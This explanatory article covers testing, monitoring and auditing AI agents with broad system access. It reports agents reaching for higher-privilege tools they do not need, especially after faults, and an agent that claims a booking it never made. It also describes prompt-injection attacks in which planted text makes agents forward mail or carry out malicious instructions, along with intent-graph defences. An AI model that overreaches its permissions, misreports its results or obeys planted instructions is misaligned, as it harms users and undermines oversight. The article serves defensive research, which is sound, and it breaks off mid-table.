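# Testing and auditing AI agents with broad system access

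## What does it mean to test, monitor and audit an agent with broad system access?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions through software tools. Some agents do one job with a few tools. Others run commands on a computer, read private files, log in to services with stored credentials and contact systems outside the organisation that uses them. Testing and auditing agents with such broad access is a young field that overlaps with software engineering, computer security and AI safety. People in the field try to establish what an agent could do with its access and, once it is running, what it has done.

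In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations never to give an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and to use agents only for low-risk tasks. Companies are nevertheless giving agents wider access. Microsoft, in *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), describes agents moving quickly into email, files, support tickets and cloud resources.

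### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. It "never runs anything", according to *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from Florida Atlantic University. When an agent deletes a file or sends an email, ordinary software carries out the action at the model's request. Engineers call that software the harness. It passes the model its context, runs its tool calls and enforces limits on them.

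*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, a note on the working folder and which folders the agent may write to, and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call.

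A single request from a user can set off hundreds of tool calls. Each result becomes part of the input for the next choice, so a misleading file that the agent opens at step 3 can still affect step 30. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the earlier material with a shorter version, and the model works from that afterward. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), information also accumulates in the full session history, which the harness keeps outside the prompt, and in a persistent memory that carries over from one run to the next.

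An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its inputs, reasoning, tool calls and results in one run. A trajectory can appear successful even when the agent has failed at its task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by telling the user the flight is booked. The actual outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a file reader, a command line or an email sender. A permission is the right to perform a given action on a given resource. The two are easy to confuse because tools listed under the same name can have different permissions. For example, one company's email tool may write only to colleagues, while another's may write to anyone. Reading needs permission too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026)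 defines a tool invocation as any request from the model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, transmit, transform, retrieve or act on information.

### Two example agents

Two invented agents illustrate these terms. The refund agent works for an online shop and is modeled on a customer-support example from Anthropic. It has 4 tools, which fetch the refund policy, verify the customer's identity, pay a refund of up to 100 dollars and send a confirmation. The harness stops the agent after 5 steps, where each step is one tool call. When a customer reports a broken kettle, the agent fetches the policy, verifies the customer's identity, refunds 40 dollars and sends a confirmation, which leaves one step for a retry.

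The operations agent looks after a company's computer systems. It has 60 tools, including a command line, the company's email and credentials for its cloud accounts, and it may take 40 steps or more on a task. An employee reports that last night's backup failed and asks the agent to find out why and fix it. The agent reads the alert in a shared mailbox, opens the related ticket, searches the logs from the command line and finds an expired password. It then fetches a new password from the credential store, edits a configuration file, runs the backup again and emails the team. Nobody specified these steps in advance, and the next failed backup may require different ones.

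The refund agent is a specialised agent, meaning it serves one kind of task and has only the tools that task needs. The operations agent is a broad-access agent, with permissions that span several systems and let it change them. An agent's failure surface is the set of ways it can fail or cause harm, given its permissions and inputs. The refund agent might pay the wrong person, ignore the policy or confirm a refund that never went through. The operations agent might delete the backup it was supposed to repair, or post the contents of the mailbox to a public website.

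### What makes access broad

"Broad" covers three properties that can vary independently: how many systems the agent can reach, whether it can change them, and how long it runs without a person watching.

An agent's reach is hard to judge from a list of its tools. A command line is only one of the operations agent's 60 tools, but it can open every program that the agent's account may run on the machine. Microsoft describes an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk on its own, but together they let the agent correlate data across all four and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Reach can also be indirect. According to *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026), an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access, or may influence another agent that can access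 the data.

An agent that searches twenty databases and writes to none has wide reach but cannot change anything. A payroll agent that edits a single database has narrow reach but can change records. The distinction between reading and changing is not always clear, because an agent that can read a secret and fetch web pages can leak the secret in the address of a page it requests. Some changes are also harder to undo than others. A person can discard a draft email but cannot take back one that has reached a customer.

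The number of actions an agent takes between human checks matters more than the number of hours it runs. The operations agent could take 40 steps with a person approving each command, or take all 40 unattended and report only at the end. Approval helps only when the person reads what they approve, and Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, point out that users often grant too much when permission prompts overwhelm them.

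### How agents inherit permissions

An agent often inherits permissions that a person or machine already had, so it can have broad access that no one decided to grant.

The most direct way to give an agent broad access is to run it under the user's own account. Unless something confines it, a coding agent on a laptop can open the same files and use the same saved logins as any other program the user starts. On cloud servers, an agent similarly starts with access keys stored in the machine's settings, rights to execute commands, and a network connection to internal services. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls this ambient authority. A sandbox, a confined space for running programs, can reduce this access but may not cover every tool. In Codex, as Bolin explains, the sandbox applies only to the built-in command-line tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their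 own limits.

For online services, the user instead clicks through a consent screen, and the service issues the agent a token, a digital pass that stands in for the user's password. The usual standard for this is OAuth. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, identifies it as the primary method of authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. A token can be limited to certain permissions, but in *Why AI agents need their own permission model*, the login-software company Auth0 warns against users connecting an agent to a customer database with every permission they hold. Those permissions fit a person's whole job, and the agent's task may need a small fraction of them.

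Access also grows gradually inside organisations. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the first use seems to involve only reading. Then the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds write access, grants more than it meant to and moves on. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case in which an organisation gives a procurement agent access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only when it first deploys the agent.

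Convenience explains much of this. An agent that lacks a permission may have to stop mid-task until a person steps in, and common ways of deploying agents accept excess permissions to reduce these interruptions, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). Minimum permissions can also be hard to determine, and Booth and colleagues treat as an open question how to set them for an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable at deployment. The refund agent's designers can list the permissions it needs in a few lines, but the operations agent's designers cannot, because they do not know which system will break next.

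Inherited access also makes it harder to establish who is responsible for an action. If the operations agent acts under an employee's account, a log entry naming the account is not enough to tell whether the employee or the agent deleted a file. Michael Scott, the security chief of the data-access company Immuta, argues in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that organisations should treat agents as lower-trust identities and not give them all of their users' access. His company sells controls of this kind, but the argument does not depend on its products.

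### Least privilege and prompt injection

The standard answer to excess access is least privilege, a rule computer scientists formalised in the 1970s. Under this rule, a program gets only the permissions its current task requires. For example, a calendar assistant that arranges meetings for one person should see that person's calendar, not the whole company's.

One danger the rule helps to contain is prompt injection, in which text placed in material the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. Suppose the operations agent opens an email from a supplier that includes a sentence telling it to forward the last ten messages in the mailbox to an outside address. The harness puts the email into the same context as the employee's request, and the model receives both as text. If the model outputs a command to forward the messages, the harness sends them with the company's credentials.

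Surapani and colleagues treat this as a problem of authority as much as of model behaviour. The supplier has no right to read the mailbox, so it uses the agent's right to do so. Security engineers have long called this pattern a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Least privilege limits the damage, even though it does not stop the model from following the planted sentence. The same sentence sent to the refund agent achieves nothing if that agent has no tool for forwarding mail. An attacker could at most try to get a refund of 100 dollars.

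### Tests, monitoring and audits

Four activities produce evidence about how an agent behaves. They differ in what they examine, when they take place and who carries them out.

| Activity | What it examines | When | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | One part alone: the model, a tool, a prompt or a filter | Before release, and again when that part changes | The developers of that part |
| End-to-end test | The assembled agent on whole tasks in a realistic environment | Before release, and again when any part changes | The team that builds or deploys the agent, or outside testers |
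| Monitoring | The agent's actions in real use | During a run or after it | A person or program that can raise an alarm |
| Audit | The agent, its permissions and its records, against stated criteria | At intervals, or after an incident or a major change | Internal reviewers or an outside body |

A component test of the refund agent might send the payment tool a request for 150 dollars and check that the tool rejects it. This requires no customer or model. An end-to-end test gives the complete agent a simulated customer and a copy of the payments database, then checks the copy for the right refund. Anthropic stresses that a test of "an agent" is a test of the harness and the model working together, so a good result for a model in one harness does not necessarily carry over to another. Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers repeat each task several times.

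Monitoring covers an agent's work with real customers and real systems, where nobody has prepared the correct answer in advance. A monitor can follow a run live and interrupt it, or review the trajectory afterwards. Reviewing it afterwards overlaps with auditing, but an audit covers more than the trajectory, so an agent can fail one without ever having done anything wrong. Microsoft wants organisations to be able to answer "what happened, under what authority, and what changed?" An auditor of the operations agent would therefore ask who approved its cloud credentials, whether it still needs them, and whether an outsider could reconstruct last night's repair from the logs.

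### Two questions about breadth

Whether broad access itself makes oversight harder, and by how much, depends on how the operations agent compares with a group of specialised agents doing the same work. The company has to look after its backups, mailboxes and cloud accounts in either case. If it replaced the operations agent with fifteen specialised agents, it would have fifteen smaller agents to examine, along with the hand-offs between them. This comparison matters more to the company than one with the refund agent, which seems easier to oversee because it has fewer tools and takes fewer steps.

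The other question is whether an agent can be trusted as a whole because each of its parts passed its tests. Suppose all 60 of the operations agent's tools pass their component tests, the model passes its own, and the filter on outgoing email catches every planted leak in a trial. The company must then decide whether those results are enough to justify connecting the agent to its real mail and cloud accounts.

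## Why are wide permissions harder to test?

An agent with wide permissions can combine its actions in far more ways than a tester can try. How much this matters depends on how many of those combinations really differ and how rare a failure the tester has to rule out.

### Counting what an agent could do

If an agent may call any of its tools at every step, the number of possible tool sequences is the number of tools raised to the power of the number of steps. The refund agent's developers could run all 1,024 of its sequences, but nobody could run all of the operations agent's. The number of unordered tool combinations grows much more slowly than the number of sequences.

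| | Refund agent | Operations agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 4 | 60 |
| Steps | 5 | 40 |
| Tool sequences | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 60⁴⁰, about 10⁷¹ |
| Pairs of tools | 6 | 1,770 |
| Triples of tools | 4 | 34,220 |

The sequence counts overstate the problem, because many sequences have the same result. An agent that reads five log files before acting can read them in 120 orders and end up with the same information. A working model would also never choose most of the remaining sequences, such as sending one email 40 times. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the same tasks five times each and found that the agents tended to pick similar types of action on every run but in varying order.

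The counts also understate the problem, because they treat each tool call as a single possibility. An email tool accepts any recipient and any text. If each call had only ten meaningfully different arguments, the refund agent would have about 100 million sequences and the operations agent about 10¹¹¹. The state of the system matters too, since a command that deletes a folder is harmless on a test machine but may be ruinous on a live one. Tests also have to account for the text the agent reads, which outsiders can write and which has no fixed list of values.

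### Testing combinations instead of sequences

Software engineers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. A program with 20 settings and five possible values for each has about 95 trillion configurations. In combinatorial testing, engineers make sure that every pair of values, or every triple, occurs together in at least one test, instead of trying every configuration. Each test covers many pairs, so far fewer tests are needed. According to *Combinatorial Testing*, a reference chapter published by IGI Global, as few as 45 tests can cover every pair in a program of that size.

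Suppose a tester wants to vary three conditions in the failed backup scenario, each with two values: whether the password is valid, whether the disk has space, and whether an employee or an outsider wrote the ticket. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values.

| Test | Password | Disk | Author of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid | Has space | Employee |
| 2 | Valid | Full | Outsider |
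| 3 | Expired | Has space | Outsider |
| 4 | Expired | Full | Employee |

Test 4 reveals a fault that occurs whenever the password has expired and the disk is full, but none of the four tests reveals a fault that occurs only when an outsider has also written the ticket.

Pairwise testing works well only if most failures depend on few conditions. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this between 1999 and 2004. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that one or two conditions caused most of the software failures they studied, three or more caused progressively fewer, and all or nearly all failures involved at most six. NIST calls this the interaction rule. According to LogiGear Magazine's *combinatorial software testing*, tests of all pairs could find between 50 and 97 percent of faults, depending on the study. In several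 studies, tests of all four-way to six-way combinations caught every fault that exhaustive testing caught, although NIST cautions that they are not guaranteed to find every defect. An earlier summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

An agent's harness and tools are ordinary software, so the interaction rule plausibly applies to them. For these parts, having more tools adds few tests. If each tool can be either working or down, five tests cover every combination of states for any two of the refund agent's 4 tools, and ten tests do the same for the operations agent's 60.

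The rule is harder to justify for the model's choices, because the NIST studies concerned conventional programs. Richard Kuhn, the NIST computer scientist behind much of the work, also says in LogiGear Magazine's interview *D. Richard Kuhn* that the choice of test values is critical unless a variable has only a small set of discrete values. A tester could sort incoming emails into "ordinary" and "contains a planted instruction", but one wording of the instruction may fool the model where another does not.

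Agents differ from conventional programs in two other ways that make them harder to test. A conventional program usually fails every time the triggering combination occurs, so one test of that combination is enough, but an agent may fail on it only once in fifty runs. Testers can also set a conventional program's inputs directly, whereas with an agent they can only arrange a situation and see which tools the model calls. To cover the operations agent's 1,770 pairs of tools, they would have to invent tasks that lead the model to use each pair. Order matters too, because reading a secret before posting to a public website is riskier than reading it afterwards. Counting both orders doubles the number of pairs to 3,540.

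### How much a clean record proves

A tester who cannot cover every combination can still run the agent on a sample of tasks and work out how often it might fail. Suppose the agent fails on any run with probability *p*, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester then looks for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

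(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a record with no failures would have been less than 5 percent likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, and says it is valid for more than 30 cases.

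After 1,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent. If customers then start 100,000 runs a day, there could still be anywhere from zero to about 300 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure. If each run lasts ten minutes, that is 57 years of testing on one copy of the agent, or three weeks on a thousand copies. A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4.7 million runs.

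The formula has no term for the number of tools, but breadth still matters because the test runs have to resemble the agent's actual work. A thousand refund requests are a good sample of what the refund agent will handle. If the operations agent does 25 kinds of job, a thousand runs come to 40 for each kind, and 40 clean runs only show that the failure rate for that kind is below about 7.5 percent. Reaching the 0.3 percent bound for every kind of job would take 25,000 runs. A group of specialised agents doing the same 25 kinds of job would need the same number, so this part of the burden comes from the variety of the work, however the company divides it.

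### The limits of testing in aviation software

Engineers of safety-critical software reached the limits of this approach decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000.

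Fixing bugs and extrapolating from the improvement did not make the method workable. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing six bugs cut the failure probability per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to show up.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, under their assumptions, someone with no prior opinion of a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. A 1,000-hour test can support a claim of a million hours only for someone who more or less believed the claim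 before the test began.

Few companies need aviation-grade reliability from an office agent, and a target of one failure in 10,000 runs takes 30,000 clean runs, which is feasible. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, their million years shrink to 1.3 years. An agent that handles a few tickets a day could benefit similarly if its developers ran thousands of simulated tickets in parallel. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their own earlier argument and agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit, but thought the doubt then shifts to whether the test setup is trustworthy and whether the check that decides between pass and fail is correct.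 For the operations agent, that check would have to detect an unwanted change in any system the agent can reach.

### Errors over many steps

Agents with wide permissions often run long tasks, over which small error rates compound. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time and steps fail independently, the chance of an error-free run is 0.999 raised to the number of steps. That is 99.5 percent for the refund agent's 5 steps, 96 percent for 40 steps and about 61 percent for 500. To reach 99.5 percent over 500 steps, an agent could make only about one error per 100,000 steps.

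Real agents violate the independence assumption in two opposite ways. An agent that mistypes a command can recover by reading the error message and trying again, but an early misdiagnosis can spoil every later step. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed runs and found that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions.

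The same work can be used to test the independence assumption on whole tasks. Kwa and colleagues, at the evaluation organisation METR, measured the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need, which is the independence assumption in another form. If so, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time should be about a third of the length at which it succeeds half the time. Kwa and colleagues had found that it was between a sixth and a quarter.

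Ord later withdrew the proposal. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded from new curve fits that the risk of failure falls during a task. This would be good news for long runs, because an agent that got through the early steps would become less likely to fail as it went on.

Zhao (2026) disputes that reading in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the risk within each task never changes. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of failing each minute on half of its tasks and a 10 percent chance on the other half. The average risk starts at 5.5 percent a minute. After 30 minutes, nearly all the runs still going are on easy tasks, so the average has dropped to about 1.5 percent, although the risk on each task is the same as at the start.

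To separate the two explanations, Zhao compared how often one run of a task succeeds with how often two runs of the same task both succeed. On METR's public data, this comparison gave no evidence that risk falls within a task for any model. In the older of two data releases, it suggested rising risk for five leading models. In the newer release, that result disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks on which people had been timed. The method depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code. Even rising risk need not mean that errors accumulate, since tasks that take people longer may be disproportionately harder for agents. The 61 percent figure is therefore a reference point that could be too high or too low, and testers who want to know how an agent performs over 500 steps have to run it for that long.

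### The same task, many times

Until recently, most agent benchmarks reported success on a single attempt. A stricter measure is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in every repeated attempt. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites an early result from 2024, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of retail tasks in one attempt but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25 percent.

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale with 18 models in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or granting an employee access to an application, and gave the agent 27 to 38 tools, depending on the type of business. Each model attempted each task 20 times, starting from a fresh copy of the databases each time. A grading program compared the final state of the databases with the required one. It accepted any route to the right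 result and rejected missing, wrong or extra changes.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts and completed 47.5 percent of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard, it would have done so on well under 1 percent of them, so its failures must be concentrated on particular tasks. On the tasks it did not always complete, it succeeded about 36 percent of the time. A company could gain a lot by restricting Opus 5 to the kinds of task it always completes. The same restriction would leave little work for the open-weight model Kimi K3, which succeeded in 57.4 percent of attempts but completed only 17.6 percent of the tasks every time. Many of the failed attempts ended without any error message, after the agent had made valid changes to the database, so a tester who looked only for failed tool calls would have missed them.

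Better models still show this variation. Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over 24 months and found that accuracy rose but reliability improved only slightly. Their definition of reliability includes consistency, tolerance of reworded instructions and well-judged confidence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models find more ways to solve a task. Reliability improved moderately on a customer-service benchmark and barely at all on one with open-ended tasks involving web browsing, files and code. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that open-ended tasks offer more ways to fail, which would be a problem for agents with broad access, but they add that differences between the benchmarks could also explain the result.

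*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) provides evidence that a broad tool can make an agent more consistent at its assigned work, even though it increases the number of other things the agent could do. The paper compares an agent that works through a command line, which is about the broadest tool there is, with one that uses a set of ready-made tools. It tests whether each agent can handle ten different instances of the same type of task without a failure. The agent with ready-made tools never managed this with any of the four models tried. The command-line agent did so for 69 percent of catalogue requests and 55 percent of form-filling tasks, but scored zero wherever it had to read or calculate a displayed value.

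Twenty attempts at 507 tasks come to more than 10,000 runs per model, and testers have to repeat them whenever the model or its tools change. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) traces the variation between runs to randomness during execution, ambiguity in the task description and variation in the agent's own behaviour, so a clearer task description can remove part of it.

### Actions that nobody can undo

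All of these figures give every failure equal weight. The refund agent's worst payment error costs 100 dollars, and the shop can ask for the money back. But if the operations agent deletes the only good backup, no later step can restore it.

Wide permissions push an agent towards rare but serious mistakes, which are hard to catch in testing, because they add rare actions with large consequences to a lot of routine ones. For example, two agents might each lose their owner an average of 10 dollars per run, one by making a 100-dollar mistake in every ten runs and the other by making a million-dollar mistake in every 100,000. A tester will notice the first problem within a few dozen runs, but a test of 1,000 runs has a 99 percent chance of missing the second.

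Rabanser and colleagues handle this by scoring severity separately. They multiply the share of runs in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, counting low severity as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because averaging it in would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent. In their customer-service tests, the newest models broke the fewest rules, and high-severity violations were rare. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

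A tester with limited time can start with the pairs of tools that include at least one whose changes can't be undone. If 6 of the operations agent's 60 tools can make such changes, this narrows the first round of testing from 1,770 pairs to 339. The company can also reduce the number of these tools, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days or holding outgoing emails for ten minutes. The command line is harder to classify, because whether its effects are permanent depends on the command. Harm can also come from pairs outside the 339, such as a tool that reads secrets and one that fetches web pages.

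## Are specialised agents easier to trust?

If the company replaces its operations agent with fifteen specialised agents, each one has fewer permissions, but the company has more agents to manage.

### The case for specialised agents

A narrow task can be specified precisely. The online shop can define a correct refund as one where the right customer receives the right amount, within the policy, and the confirmation goes out only after the payment. A tester can check every run against that definition. A task like "Find out why the backup failed and fix it" can't be specified this way, because the right repair depends on the cause. A tester can confirm that the backup ran, but to judge the repair they would also have to know everything the agent should have left alone.

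Narrow work also follows a recognisable routine. The refund agent makes the same four calls in nearly the same order all day, so a payment before the identity check stands out. The operations agent may search a mailbox on Monday and edit a network setting on Tuesday. New combinations of calls are normal for it, so a reviewer learns little from seeing one.

Permissions also limit the damage even if the model behaves badly. The payment tool rejects any refund above 100 dollars, however badly the model misreads a message. The shop needs a daily limit as well, because an attacker who obtained 5,000 refunds of 100 dollars would cost it half a million dollars.

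An early form of this argument predates tool-using language models. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned picturing very capable AI as a single goal-directed mind and described it instead as a range of services that perform tasks. Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, summarises each service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. The refund agent, with its payment limit, 4 tools and 5 steps, fits that description. Drexler's bounds apply to what a service does, not how capable it is, so the shop could use the best available model in the refund agent and keep every limit.

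### The case for broad agents

Narrow limits can block useful work, including the unforeseen jobs for which a company most wanted an agent. Suppose a specialised backup agent has no access to the credential store. When it finds an expired password, it has to stop and report the problem, and an employee has to finish the repair. If this happens every week, somebody will probably give the agent the missing permission permanently, and after a year of such fixes the agent is no longer narrow.

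One agent with broad access may be easier to monitor than many specialised agents, each with its own instructions, permissions and logs. A reviewer with ten hours a week can spend all ten on the operations agent, but only 40 minutes on each of fifteen specialists. The operations agent's trajectory also covers the whole repair, from the alert to the final email. If a repair by several specialists fails, the reviewer first has to work out which of their records belong together.

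Having more agents also multiplies maintenance. Instructions and tests tend to become tied to one model's behaviour, and a newer model can break them. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production*, a 2025 study by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, had to keep older models running alongside new ones for this reason. With fifteen agents, a company could face that problem fifteen times at every model update. If all fifteen run on the same model, they also share its weaknesses, so a planted sentence that manipulates one may well work on the rest, although each can do less damage.

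The argument about monitoring has a weak point, since a reviewer has to recognise a bad action as well as see it. The operations agent produces fewer records, but each one is harder to judge. Overall, it could be easier or harder to review, probably depending on how varied the work is.

### What companies deploy

Companies that deploy agents have mostly limited how much the agents do without human intervention. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They based their main findings on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 respondents who answered the question about steps, 68 percent said their agent ran at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent said fewer than 5.

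Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams set the sequence of subtasks in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each subtask but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox. Other teams gave their agents read-only access, or put a layer of simpler commands between the agent and the live system.

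Pan and colleagues also report that 74 percent of deployed agents depend primarily on human evaluation. That figure comes from 31 answers to a question that allowed several choices, and 52 percent of the same respondents used a language model as a judge. The 74 percent is more safely read as the share of teams that had people check the agent's output, whether or not this was their main method.

These numbers show how teams deploy agents while reliability is still their biggest difficulty, but not whether narrow agents fail less. Pan and colleagues did not measure failure rates, and they studied only systems that had already reached users, which leaves out abandoned projects, both narrow and broad. Many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks. The human checks also complicate any comparison, because an agent looks safe whatever its own error rate if a person catches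 its mistakes.

An agent that stops after five steps can still hold administrator credentials, so a short run does not guarantee narrow access. In the survey, 69 percent of agents retrieved confidential data.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of these turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

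The coding tool figures are in minutes, while Pan and colleagues counted steps across 26 fields. Minutes cannot be converted into steps, so the two sets of figures cannot show a trend. They do suggest that an average is a poor guide to the runs that matter most for oversight.

The same data show that users supervise differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but an interruption can prevent damage only if it comes before the harmful action.

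### How agents use spare permissions

Experiments show that agents use permissions they don't need, particularly when something else has gone wrong. These permissions would do little harm if agents never used them.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a choice between lower-privilege and higher-privilege tools. A request about a calendar, for example, might come with one tool that reads the calendar and another that opens the whole workspace, including emails and files. Each of the 544 simulated scenarios offered three tools of each kind, any of which could complete the task. The researchers made lower-privilege tools fail temporarily with faults unrelated to permissions, such as connection errors. They counted the scenarios in which an agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the lower-privilege ones.

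Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The small open-weight model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9 percent. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 all stayed below 10 percent. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but it did so in 13 more after trying one modest tool and in 35 more after trying two.

The measure is strict, since an engineer might also use administrator access after two failed attempts, but it describes a real difference between broad and specialised agents. A specialised agent without the powerful tool would have had to try the third modest one, or stop and report the fault. For most models, tasks involving cloud services and other infrastructure were among the worst, and the operations agent does this kind of work.

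Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its unnecessary use of powerful tools. After Yang and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-7B this way, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but its unnecessary use of powerful tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. The requests in the tool-use scenarios are harmless, so a model that has learned only to recognise harmful requests has not learned to avoid powerful tools it does not need.

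Attackers can also use spare permissions. For *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built GrantBox, a test environment with ten real tool servers that offer 122 privilege-sensitive tools for managing cloud systems, databases and personal data. A language model generated 100 ordinary requests, which need 5.67 tools on average, and 50 malicious instructions with plausible reasons attached. The researchers planted these instructions in material the agent would read, in 500 combinations for each model and way of working.

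Averaged over four models, agents that decided each step as they went carried out the planted instruction in 90.55 percent of cases, compared with 79.05 percent for agents that first wrote a complete plan. A plan gives the model something to compare a strange instruction with, although planning first did not lower the rate for DeepSeek-v3.

GrantBox shows how little these models resisted attacks without added defences. It does not show that the number of tools was the cause, because Zhang and colleagues did not run the same attacks on agents with fewer permissions. GrantBox also connects an agent to the servers its task needs, so any one agent may not have had access to all 122 tools.

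### Narrowing a broad agent for each task

The company can choose differently for each task. The operations agent could have access to 60 tools in principle, while the harness allows only those needed for tonight's repair, such as the log search, the backup program and the password for one system. The limits would expire when the repair was done.

An agent's limits have to be set somehow, and asking a person to approve each call is a weak method. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) cites an Anthropic finding that users accepted about 93 percent of permission prompts.

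A program can instead derive the limits from the user's request. Shavit (2026), who works at the security vendor Silverfort, tested such a system in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*. Before the agent reads anything, a language model uses the request and the list of available tools to write a plan of which tools the task should need, which values their arguments may take and which steps must come before others. Ordinary code then compares every tool call with the plan.

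In one test, the user asks who is coming to an event. The event's description contains a planted instruction to email an outside address. The plan covers only calendar and contact lookups, so the code blocks the email. The planted text cannot add to the plan, because the agent completed the plan before opening the event.

Shavit applied the checks to recorded runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated email, chat, travel and banking tools. The table gives results for 76 tasks. An attack counts as successful if it worked in the original run and the checks would have missed its first malicious call. Flagged calls are either sent for review or blocked.

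| Checks applied | Attacks that succeed | Harmless tasks with a flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
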